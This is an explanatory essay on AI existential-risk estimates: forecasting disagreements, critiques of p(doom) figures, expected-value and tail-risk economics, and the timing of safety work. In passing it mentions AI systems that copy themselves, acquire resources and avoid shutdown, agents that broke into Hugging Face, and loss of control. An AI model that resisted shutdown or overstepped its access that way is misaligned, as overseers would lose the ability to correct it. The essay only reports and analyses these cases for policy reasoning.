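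The organisers reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. In a follow-up project, people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger looked for questions whose answers would most reduce their disagreement. Their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. The most useful question they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point.

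Much of the disagreement came from broader views about the world, such as how quickly societies change and how well they cope with new dangers. It was also partly about timing, because the sceptics expected powerful AI to take longer. Many of them were still worried about the long term. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The difference in expected timing affects when to prepare more than whether to prepare.

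By 2025, some of the tournament's short-range forecasts could be scored. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. For example, the superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on short-range questions were not consistently more or less worried about extinction.

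The mathematics result is a reason to distrust low estimates that depend on AI progressing slowly. The superforecasters also thought humanity would probably survive powerful AI once it arrived. The result does not test that belief, and nobody, including the experts, has a track record on the question.

### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They examine possible justifications for such probabilities and find none adequate.

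Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, a set of comparable cases that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by perhaps 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Extinction by AI has no close precedent. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and large accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

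A well-tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, yet astronomers can estimate how often one happens. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, and can calculate how much energy would cause a global disaster. No comparable theory connects AI capability, the decisions of governments and companies, and human survival. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

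A good track record may not be enough reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and ordinary scoring hardly detects exaggerated estimates of small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they would need on the order of a hundred million questions before the better forecaster was 95% likely to score higher under a common scoring rule.

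This number depends heavily on the test. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong as a general claim about small risks. But a forecaster who passed this easier test would have shown skill at predicting rare events in general, and that skill might not extend to an event unlike any other.

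Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the Scripps News report that scientific claims must be open to disproof. A prediction of 10% within a decade barely meets that standard, because ten years of survival would fit both 10% and 0.01% almost equally well.

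Some researchers decline to give a number. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and others said too little is known for an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. An average includes only the people who gave a number, so it can make a field look more confident in its numbers than it is.

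Narayanan and Kapoor object only to basing public policy on forecasts, which they accept may help companies and other private decision makers. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify. Saeri and colleagues caution that their own results summarize expert belief and are not tested real-world frequencies. MIT Sloan nevertheless describes the risks as far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk, a comparison that treats a panel's beliefs as if they were measured rates of failure.

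### Refusing to give a number

Doubts about the evidence apply to low estimates as much as to high ones. If no evidence supports an estimate of 10%, none supports LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% either, and an estimate of zero is harder to defend than both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody has access to an objective probability but says subjective estimates are still useful for setting priorities.

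A decision can also imply a probability that nobody has stated. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without it, the expected benefit is

p × 0.5 × $10 trillion,

which is greater than the cost whenever p is above 0.2%. A government that understood these figures and rejected the safeguard as too expensive would be acting as if p were lower than that. Declining to write down a value for p would not change this.

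Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which helps under many different assumptions, rather than acting as if the risk were zero. Officials can often compare policies without settling on one probability. The safeguard in the example is worthwhile at both 1% and 30%, so officials don't need to choose between those figures to adopt it. But a measure that cost $1 trillion would be worthwhile only above 20%, so the decision would depend on which figure they accepted. Their demand for better justification is most convincing for the most expensive policies.

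In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania noted that a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concluded that the field "can't agree on anything". One reader replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, trying to make the chance far smaller. The spread is too wide for anyone to treat the median as an established fact, but the answers still have practical content, because three-quarters of respondents gave at least 1%.

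Another reader pointed out that some optimists may give low estimates because they expect governments to regulate AI. Citing those estimates as a reason not to regulate would then be a mistake, because they would not hold without regulation. For example, some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. Williams's 70% is conditional on the opposite. A survey meant to inform a choice between policies should ask for a separate probability under each one, as Saeri and colleagues did with their two scenarios.

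Two people could both put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and disagree about whether that is acceptable. In a survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts questioned put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for continuing to pursue global AI leadership.

### Means and medians

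Suppose an analyst thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 30%, depending on facts about AI that nobody knows yet. The median of these is 1%. The mean is

(0.1% + 1% + 30%) / 3 ≈ 10.4%.

Both numbers correctly describe the same beliefs, although one is ten times the other. Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that many published estimates hide a distribution of this shape. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps in a model based on Carlsmith's. All six must happen for an out-of-control AI to disempower humanity. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Bates instead treated each step's probability as uncertain, calculated a distribution of results, and reported a best estimate of 1.6%. On his figures, the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

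A smaller example shows why the results differ so much. Imagine four steps, each equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening. The average chance for each step is 50%, so the mean chance that all four happen is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But in 11 of the 16 possible combinations, at least two steps have only a 10% chance, and the product is at most 0.9² × 0.1², or 0.8%. The median is therefore 0.8%, while a few high-risk combinations raise the mean to 6.25%.

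This depends on the uncertainties being independent. If a single unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control AI, made all four steps likely or all four unlikely, the risk would be either about 66% or 0.01%, and the mean would rise to about 33%. Some dependence is plausible, since someone who expects developers to find alignment difficult may well also expect AI systems to gain dangerous amounts of power. Bates cautions that his results hold only under quite specific assumptions about how the risk is structured. He also stresses that a low risk is not negligible, and says he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if it carried a 1.6% chance of killing him.

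The mean is the right number for weighing the costs and benefits of a measure that would reduce the risk by the same proportion in every case. In the example with three possibilities, a safeguard that cut the risk by a fifth would lower the probability of a catastrophe by about 2.1 percentage points on average. An analyst who used the median would estimate a reduction of 0.2 percentage points and might wrongly reject the safeguard.

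The median describes a typical view better than the mean does, because a few extreme answers cannot move it far. It also shows whether the risk is more likely than not to be below a given level. In the example, the risk is probably below 3%, even though the mean is 10.4%.

The whole distribution matters for decisions about research. Suppose a costly restriction is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%. A government relying on the mean should impose it. If a study could reveal which of the three possibilities was true, there would be a two-in-three chance of learning that the restriction was unnecessary and a one-in-three chance of learning that the risk was three times the mean. Bates therefore recommends spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

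The mean has its own weakness because it depends mostly on the highest possibility. If the analyst lowered the weight on 30% from a third to a tenth and divided the rest equally between the other two possibilities, the mean would fall from 10.4% to about 3.5%, while the median would stay at 1%. The highest possibility may also have the least evidence behind it.

The logarithmic rule, a common way to score forecasts, gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the mean. In the example, the mean is 10.4%, far above the median but only about a third of the highest possibility. An honest forecaster's answer could therefore look inflated to someone who expected a median. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments for upward bias is that the rule penalizes a forecaster without limit for giving zero probability to something that then happens. They mistakenly infer that an unsure forecaster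 should answer from the higher end of their range.

The same choice arises with AI Impacts' results, which have a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The mean is the right figure for comparing a policy's costs and benefits if the analyst considers every respondent equally likely to be right. An analyst who thinks the most extreme answers are also the least careful should use a lower figure, and should state and justify the size of the reduction.

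## Does not knowing how bad it could be make safety work more urgent?

Imagine two disasters that AI might cause. One would kill 100 million people for certain. The other would kill 20 million people with a probability of 99% and 8 billion, which is nearly everyone, with a probability of 1%. The expected number of deaths in the uncertain disaster is

0.99 × 20 million + 0.01 × 8 billion = 99.8 million,

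almost the same as in the certain one. Someone who counts only expected deaths should be willing to pay about the same to prevent either.

A planner who prepares only for the most likely outcome would judge the uncertain disaster to be a fifth as bad as the certain one. This would leave out about 80% of the uncertain disaster's expected deaths, which come from a very unlikely outcome. Uncertainty about severity can therefore make safety work more important than a best guess suggests, even for someone who is not especially averse to extreme outcomes.

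Risk aversion is one reason to put more effort into the uncertain disaster than into the certain one. Suppose the badness of a disaster rises with the number of deaths to the power of 1.5, so that four times as many deaths are eight times as bad. The uncertain disaster is then about seven times as bad as the certain one. A power above 1 might be reasonable if larger disasters leave too few doctors, farmers and engineers to look after the survivors. But each victim loses the same amount however many others die, so someone who cares only about the victims has no reason to use a power above 1.

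Another reason is that extinction is irreversible, whereas the survivors of a disaster that killed 100 million people could rebuild. Extinction also prevents future generations from existing. If humanity would otherwise have 100 billion descendants, a 1% chance of extinction means a billion fewer of them in expectation, which is ten times the expected deaths in either disaster. People disagree about how much weight these future lives deserve. Counting them fully and adding a separate penalty for irreversibility risks counting the same loss twice, because much of what makes extinction irreversible is that no later generations follow.

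### What the work can change

None of these reasons applies if the available work prevents only the smaller disaster. The table compares three programmes that cost the same and counts only people alive today.

| Programme | Expected lives saved in the certain disaster | Expected lives saved in the uncertain disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine that halves the deaths unless everyone dies | 50 million | 9.9 million |
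| Containment that cuts the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% | None | 8 million |
| Containment that cuts the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.5% | None | 39.9 million |

A government that could buy only emergency medicine should use it in the certain disaster, however frightening the other one is. Containment would have to remove about 63% of the chance of extinction to save as many lives as medicine does in the certain disaster. If the 100 billion descendants count too, cutting the chance from 1% to 0.9% already saves about 108 million lives on average, far more than medicine does. People who disagree about whether to count future generations can therefore also disagree about which work to fund.

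The expected benefit of a piece of safety work is how much it reduces the probability of each outcome, multiplied by the loss in that outcome and summed over all outcomes. A vast possible loss is therefore a good reason to search for work that would prevent it, but not a reason to do work that leaves its probability unchanged.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument that unknown severity should dominate a decision comes from the economics of climate change. The economist Martin Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to guarantee their descendants one extra unit of consumption, when nobody can put an upper limit on the damage from warming (Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*). Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's. An extra unit is worth more to poorer people, and Weitzman takes its value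 to be C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. The amount people should give up today is

E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)],

where β discounts the future and E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

This average would be finite if the logarithm of C followed a normal distribution and analysts knew how widely outcomes were spread. But they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, so they must allow for the chance that it is larger than their estimate. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a distribution with a "fat tail", in which probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman shows that E[M] then becomes infinite. Collecting more data does not remove the problem, because no finite record contains enough extreme events to establish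 how rare they are.

The result arises because damage eventually rises faster than probability falls. Suppose that each halving of consumption doubles the loss of wellbeing, and that the probability of a disaster falls with the tenth power of the number of halvings. A disaster with two halvings is then about a thousand times less likely than one with one halving, so it adds much less to the expected loss. But a disaster with fifteen halvings is twice as bad as one with fourteen and slightly more than half as likely, so it adds more. Each further halving then adds more than the one before, and the total has no limit. With a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution, the probability would keep falling faster than the damage rose.

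Fourteen halvings would leave people with about a sixteen-thousandth of today's consumption, and nobody could live on that. Weitzman therefore sets a floor below which everyone dies. He derives it from a quantity λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. On his assumptions with η = 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of destruction works out as

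w = qλ / (1 + qλ).

For the life of one person, Weitzman puts λ at roughly 100 times annual consumption. If the same figure held for civilisation, removing a 0.5% risk of destruction would be worth a third of all consumption. It would be worth 83% with λ = 1,000, a figure he uses as an example, and 98% with λ = 10,000. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer still depends mostly on λ, which nobody knows. Under the theorem, E[M] grows without limit as λ does. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

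### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that the loss becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. On this assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the probability of a collision were 10⁻²⁰, or a number with a million zeros after the decimal point. Nordhaus thinks near-zero consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, and Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, agrees that placing unlimited value on extra consumption makes little sense.

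The tail must also be very fat for E[M] to be infinite. In Nordhaus's simplified model, the probability of ending up near consumption level c shrinks as c^k, and E[M] is infinite only if η is at least 1 + k. To estimate k, he collected data on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. With k = 3, η would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than the risk aversion people normally show. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but it does little to settle the question for a global catastrophe, because the countries in his data suffered while much of the world was intact and could trade with them or send aid. Weitzman's warning about finite records also applies here.

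Tests on climate models have not settled the argument either. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem on three models. Two did not support it, and the third supported it only when the distant future carried a lot of weight. A meta-analysis of other estimates could not reject the theorem.

Nordhaus's most important objection for safety work is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but not what policy could do about it. If nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, their severity should not affect what society builds to stop the others.

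### What carries over to AI

The infinity doesn't carry over to AI if the loss is limited to the people now alive, because extinction then sets a maximum death toll. It could return for someone who counts an unlimited number of future people or fears outcomes worse than extinction. For everyone else, the useful lesson is that a decision can be very sensitive to its least likely outcomes.

Nordhaus suggests a way to test for this. An engineer writing a building code might plan first for earthquakes that happen once a century, then for those that happen once in a thousand years, and so on. If the code soon stops changing, the rarest earthquakes can be ignored. If it changes a great deal before it settles, Nordhaus calls this "weak tail dominance", and if it never settles, "strong tail dominance". The uncertain disaster at the start of this section shows weak tail dominance. Expected deaths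 are about 20 million if we leave out everything less likely than 2%, and 100 million if we include the 1% case, but there is no worse case to add. Estimates of AI risk that count only present people will often show weak tail dominance too, so analysts should include extinction but need not treat it as infinitely bad.

Weitzman suggests deciding which dangers deserve such treatment by asking how much we know about their extremes, either from observation or from a theory that limits them. Astronomers have records of asteroid impacts. Countless genetic changes have already occurred through evolution, so he thinks modified crops are unlikely to overrun wild plants. He found no similar reassurance about the climate. He listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen other possible nightmares but felt that none was nearly as critical as climate change, a judgement he called "little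 more than raw intuition". Nobody has records of what happens when AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them, or a theory that limits the damage, so by Weitzman's test AI now looks more like climate change than like asteroids.

Weitzman also asked, without claiming to know the answers, whether his principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and how to compare the fat tail of a danger with the fat tails of the proposed solutions. That comparison is difficult for AI because the technology might also help to prevent other catastrophes, such as pandemics. Slowing its development might therefore reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe while increasing the risk of others.

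### Learning before an irreversible step

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a different reason for caution that requires neither risk aversion nor fat tails. They considered whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and people will later learn more about what the area is worth. Preserving it keeps both choices open. A planner who compares only the expected benefits of developing now and never developing leaves out the value of being able to decide later, and so develops too much. Economists call this added reason to preserve the irreversibility effect.

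Suppose a company could publish an AI model in a form that anyone can copy, so that nobody can ever recall it. The model would bring benefits of $10 billion this year and $10 billion next year. There is a 30% chance that it would also enable $50 billion of harm next year, and by then researchers will know whether it is dangerous. The expected value of publishing now is

20 − 0.3 × 50 = $5 billion.

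If the company waits, it loses this year's benefit, but it can publish next year if the model turns out to be safe and withhold it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10, or $7 billion, which is better than publishing now, even though publishing now has a positive expected value. If the company could recall the model before it did any harm, publishing now would be worth 10 + 0.7 × 10, or $17 billion, and waiting would be a mistake.

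The effect depends on learning something in time. If researchers would know no more next year than they do now, publishing next year would have an expected value of 10 − 15, or −$5 billion. The company would then never publish after waiting, and would have given up $5 billion for nothing. Irving's fear that the answers about AI will come too late is a problem for this argument. Late answers would remove the special value of waiting and make work that would produce answers sooner more valuable. They would not justify carelessness, since anyone who expects to learn nothing may still think the danger too great.

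Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), asked whether the prospect of better science should make people more careful today about dangers that build up with consumption, as pollution does. People who cannot undo today's damage have a reason to do less of it. But people who expect to understand the danger better can also expect to handle it better, which lets them take more risk now. When nothing is irreversible and people have the kind of utility function that Weitzman uses, expecting to learn justifies more caution only if η is below 1. At Weitzman's value of 2, it justifies less caution, unless the effect of irreversibility is strong enough to outweigh the advantage of learning.

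Precaution can be hard to reverse too. Weitzman points out that greenhouse gases might turn out to be a hugely expensive and irreversible mistake, but so might massive investment in clean technology that the world did not fully need. In the AI model example, suppose that waiting requires a legal ban, which has a chance r of staying in force even if the model proves safe. Waiting is then worth 7 × (1 − r) billion dollars, which is less than publishing now if r is above about 29%. Delaying a medicine also does irreversible harm, because people die whom it would have saved.

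In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects this kind of overshooting because he thinks societies tend to regulate technologies too heavily, so he is reluctant to campaign for more AI regulation. He describes this view as his personal bias, which makes it more useful as a warning than as an estimate of r. Overshooting also matters much less for research than for bans, since a government can stop funding a research programme at the next budget.

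### How low should the bar be?

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell tries to justify concern about AI with as few assumptions as possible. He argues that humanity will eventually develop superintelligent AI, and that reasonable people should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long, and that even slower progress might gradually disempower people. Since we should not neglect credible near-term risks of this size, he concludes that AI risk deserves urgent investigation and precautionary measures.

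The 1% in this argument is the chance that superintelligence arrives, so the chance of catastrophe could be well below it. Chappell's argument is a good reply to people who think the subject isn't worth discussing, but it leaves open whether the right response is ten more researchers or an international treaty.

A commenter on Chappell's post argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is normally far below 1%, and that present systems are not progressing towards it. Chappell answered that its arrival is much more likely in a decade when AI has surprised almost everyone and many experts take the possibility seriously. The commenter also argued that AI safety already receives plenty of attention, and that nobody can usefully study a technology that does not exist. Chappell said he did not know enough about safety research to judge. This second objection is more important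 because it concerns what safety work can change. It was easier to make in January 2026 than it is now, because researchers can now study the agents that broke into Hugging Face, although they can't be sure that what they learn will apply to more capable systems.

Another philosopher, Huw Price, puts the case for a low standard of proof into a slogan: the bigger the possible damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously (Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*). Borrowing an example from Heather Douglas, he compares emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real danger that action would have prevented. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above

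p* = F / (F + M).

If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary test, doctors should test anyone whose chance of having a heart attack is above 1%. The formula supports Price's slogan, but it also implies that the greater a precaution's downsides, the more likely the danger must be to justify it. Price is right that people who want to dismiss the risk entirely have a heavy burden of proof, but so do people who want measures with very large downsides.

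Price suggests one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. A one-in-10-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. Road accidents kill more than a million people every year, so expected deaths among people alive today are not enough to justify such a strict limit. The limit would need a further reason, such as giving great weight to future generations. It is also unclear whether it would apply to each AI model, each year or the whole development of advanced AI.

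In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Tokson replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. He notes that governments have long regulated dangers they could not measure precisely, including pandemics and genetic modification. When a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

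Maximin is attractive because it doesn't need exact probabilities, but once it applies, it ignores probability completely. A policymaker following it would choose the certain disaster of the two at the start of this section, even if the other carried only a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. Tokson avoids this by requiring the risk to be "nontrivial", so officials must still judge roughly how likely the catastrophe is. Maximin also gives no guidance when the worst outcome is the same under every policy. Unregulated AI might kill everyone, but so might a pandemic that faster AI research would have stopped. Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if its costs outweighed the harm it prevented. This makes his conclusion more reasonable, but it brings back the cost-benefit comparison that maximin was supposed to replace.

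### Tiny probabilities and false alarms

If severity is large enough, a tiny probability can outweigh everything else. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save 0.008 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. If extinction would also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, the project would save 10,000 in expectation, and should take priority over a hospital that would certainly save 9,000. By this reasoning, people could justify a bigger budget just by assuming a larger future population.

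One response is to limit how bad any loss can count as being, as Nordhaus does. Another is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, though Weitzman objects that any cut-off is arbitrary and that a small, imprecise probability is not zero. A third is that the estimates for AI are not tiny. Chappell's argument starts from 1%, and three-quarters of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1% or more. The objection is therefore a weak reason for society to ignore AI risk as a whole. It is much stronger against a particular project whose supporters multiply a minute effect by an enormous future, because they can rarely be sure that the effect is positive. If the project is as likely to raise the chance of extinction by one in a trillion as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero however many people the future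 might contain.

A low bar for action also produces many false alarms. If a government acted on 100 separate dangers, each with a 1% probability, it should expect about 99 of them to be false. This may be worthwhile when each precaution imposes little burden and a real danger would be terrible. But the total burden can be large, and after enough false alarms the public may stop listening. A government can reduce this burden by starting with research and monitoring, and saving burdensome restrictions for dangers that still look serious afterwards.

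### The climb argument

Safety work could also make a catastrophe worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. They argue that safety measures could similarly postpone the first serious AI failure until the systems are powerful enough to do far more damage.

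Their argument has four premises. The first is that a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will certainly occur. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result. The third is that safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure. The fourth is that people should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

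Suppose that a failure in the first year would kill 15,000 people and that the toll grows by half each year as AI becomes more powerful. If the chance of a first failure is 50% a year, the expected number of deaths in that failure is

15,000 × 0.5 / (1 − 1.5 × 0.5) = 30,000.

If safety work cuts the yearly chance of failure to 40%, the failure tends to come later, and the same calculation gives about 60,000 deaths. That is double the expected harm without the safety work, even though the work makes each year safer.

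This result depends on the premise that failure is certain. If the safety work also had more than about a one-in-nine chance each year of making AI permanently safe, provided that no failure had come first, the expected toll would fall below 30,000 again. Cappelen and colleagues call the hope that safety can improve faster than danger grows "Optimism", and they doubt it for reasons beyond the fallibility of people and equipment. They argue that safety is harder to achieve than damage because it requires precision, much as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes exceed safety, with worse results the later this happened. These points are strongest if AI's power to do harm grows indefinitely and without limit, and weaker if the dangerous period is short or people stop making AI more powerful.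 Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a maximum level of damage would also limit the argument. Once AI could kill everyone, delaying the failure further would not raise the death toll, and would give people more years to live.

A second reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call "mitigation", is to accept that AI will fail but try to limit the damage. In the example, safety work that also halved the deaths in any failure would bring the expected toll back to 30,000. They answer that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it, and that mitigation may delay failures. But they don't object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, and they concede that some safeguards make failures both less likely and less harmful. Handles fixed to the rock could do the same for a climber's falls, and using them might be a good idea even if the climber went higher.

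The remaining reply, "Holism", is that the severity of the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate it with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be fifteen times as deadly. They answer that for AI the later disasters are not certain, and that an early disaster might prompt people to prevent them. This is possible, but elsewhere in the paper they doubt that people could learn from failures quickly enough.

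Their argument therefore depends on small failures stopping, or at least slowing, the development of more capable AI. The evidence so far gives this little support. The Hugging Face incident was far below their threshold of 10,000 deaths, and OpenAI suspended only part of its training for two weeks. If developers resume after each failure, preventing the early failures saves lives without making the last one any worse.

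The claim that safety work leads to more powerful AI is most plausible for work that also makes AI more useful. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it easier to sell, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding and so progress faster. The claim is less plausible for a test that leads a developer to stop, or for a reliable way to shut a system down. Cappelen and colleagues ask advocates of safety measures to state which reply to the argument they are relying on. It is reasonable to ask the same of any company that presents a new safeguard as a reason to release a more powerful model.

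## When should safety work be done if nobody knows the date?

Safety work can come too late, if dangerous AI arrives before anyone can use the results, or too early, if researchers spend years on a problem that turns out not to matter. Because nobody knows the date of arrival, researchers can't plan backwards from it. They have to choose between work that produces results soon and work that takes longer but may achieve more, with only a rough idea of how likely each date is.

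### What to do early and what to leave until later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered which kinds of work people should do first. His main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. A researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that another risk was worse, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Nobody could have experimented on a large language model in 2014, because the design behind today's models dates from 2017.

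Other kinds of work are more valuable the earlier they happen. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner wastes less effort. People who train early have longer to use their skills. Recruitment can compound, because new members recruit others, and Ord thinks an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He adds that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse. Some research also has "serial depth", meaning it has many stages that must be completed one after another. Extra workers can't fully make up for a late start on such research, though Ord was less certain of this than of the other points.

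He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on strategy or growth could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended about a decade of mostly strategy, training and recruitment, with more direct research after that. Some direct research was still worth doing early, such as to find out whether a risk was credible or to earn the subject academic respect.

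That decade ended in 2024. When Ord wrote, expert surveys implied that roughly human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, but his own median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is now 2038. Recruits have less time to bring in others, and researchers can better see what work is needed because they can study working AI agents. By the essay's reasoning, direct research should now make up a much larger share of the work.

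### Why an unlikely early date can deserve extra effort

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for direct research now. If AI arrives early, only people already working on safety can help, so each of them may make a bigger difference than if it arrives late, after many others have had time to contribute.

This argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose the work needed to make AI safe is equally likely to be 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then raises the chance of success by a third. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by another third, but takes ten times as much additional work. The chance of success grows with the logarithm of the work done, so an extra researcher-year raises it by an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is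 the total work done before the deadline.

Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with AI arriving "later", in the 50 years after that. In his first model, the value of extra work on the soon scenario relative to the later one is

(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon).

Here p is the probability of each scenario and n is how relevant today's work would prove to be, allowing for nearsightedness. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated these ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. They thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but by their estimates extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable.

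The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that a 1% increase in the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher until the deadline. The relative value of work on each scenario then depends on how much work it has already received. The median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and tentatively concluded that people should pay more attention to early arrival.

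Neither result is precise. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimates of all three ratios and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the assumption about returns also has a large effect. If the chance of success grew with the square root of the work done, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the advantage of early-arrival work would almost disappear. But forecasts since 2015 have moved in favour of his conclusion. With the other estimates unchanged, even the second model favours the soon scenario once it is more than a third as likely as the later one.

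### A five-year project or a ten-year project?

After publishing *The Precipice*, Ord thought there was no time for another book. In his essay for Forethought, he says he overestimated how strong this argument was. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1-in-5 chance of arriving by then. If the book would be useless in that case and fully useful otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be with no deadline.

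The same reasoning can favour even slower projects. Suppose that a ten-year project, such as founding a research field, would be worth twice as much as the book, and that the chance of transformative AI arriving within ten years is 45%. The project's expected value is 2 × 0.55 = 1.1, compared with 0.8 for the book, so it is the better choice despite the higher chance of finishing too late.

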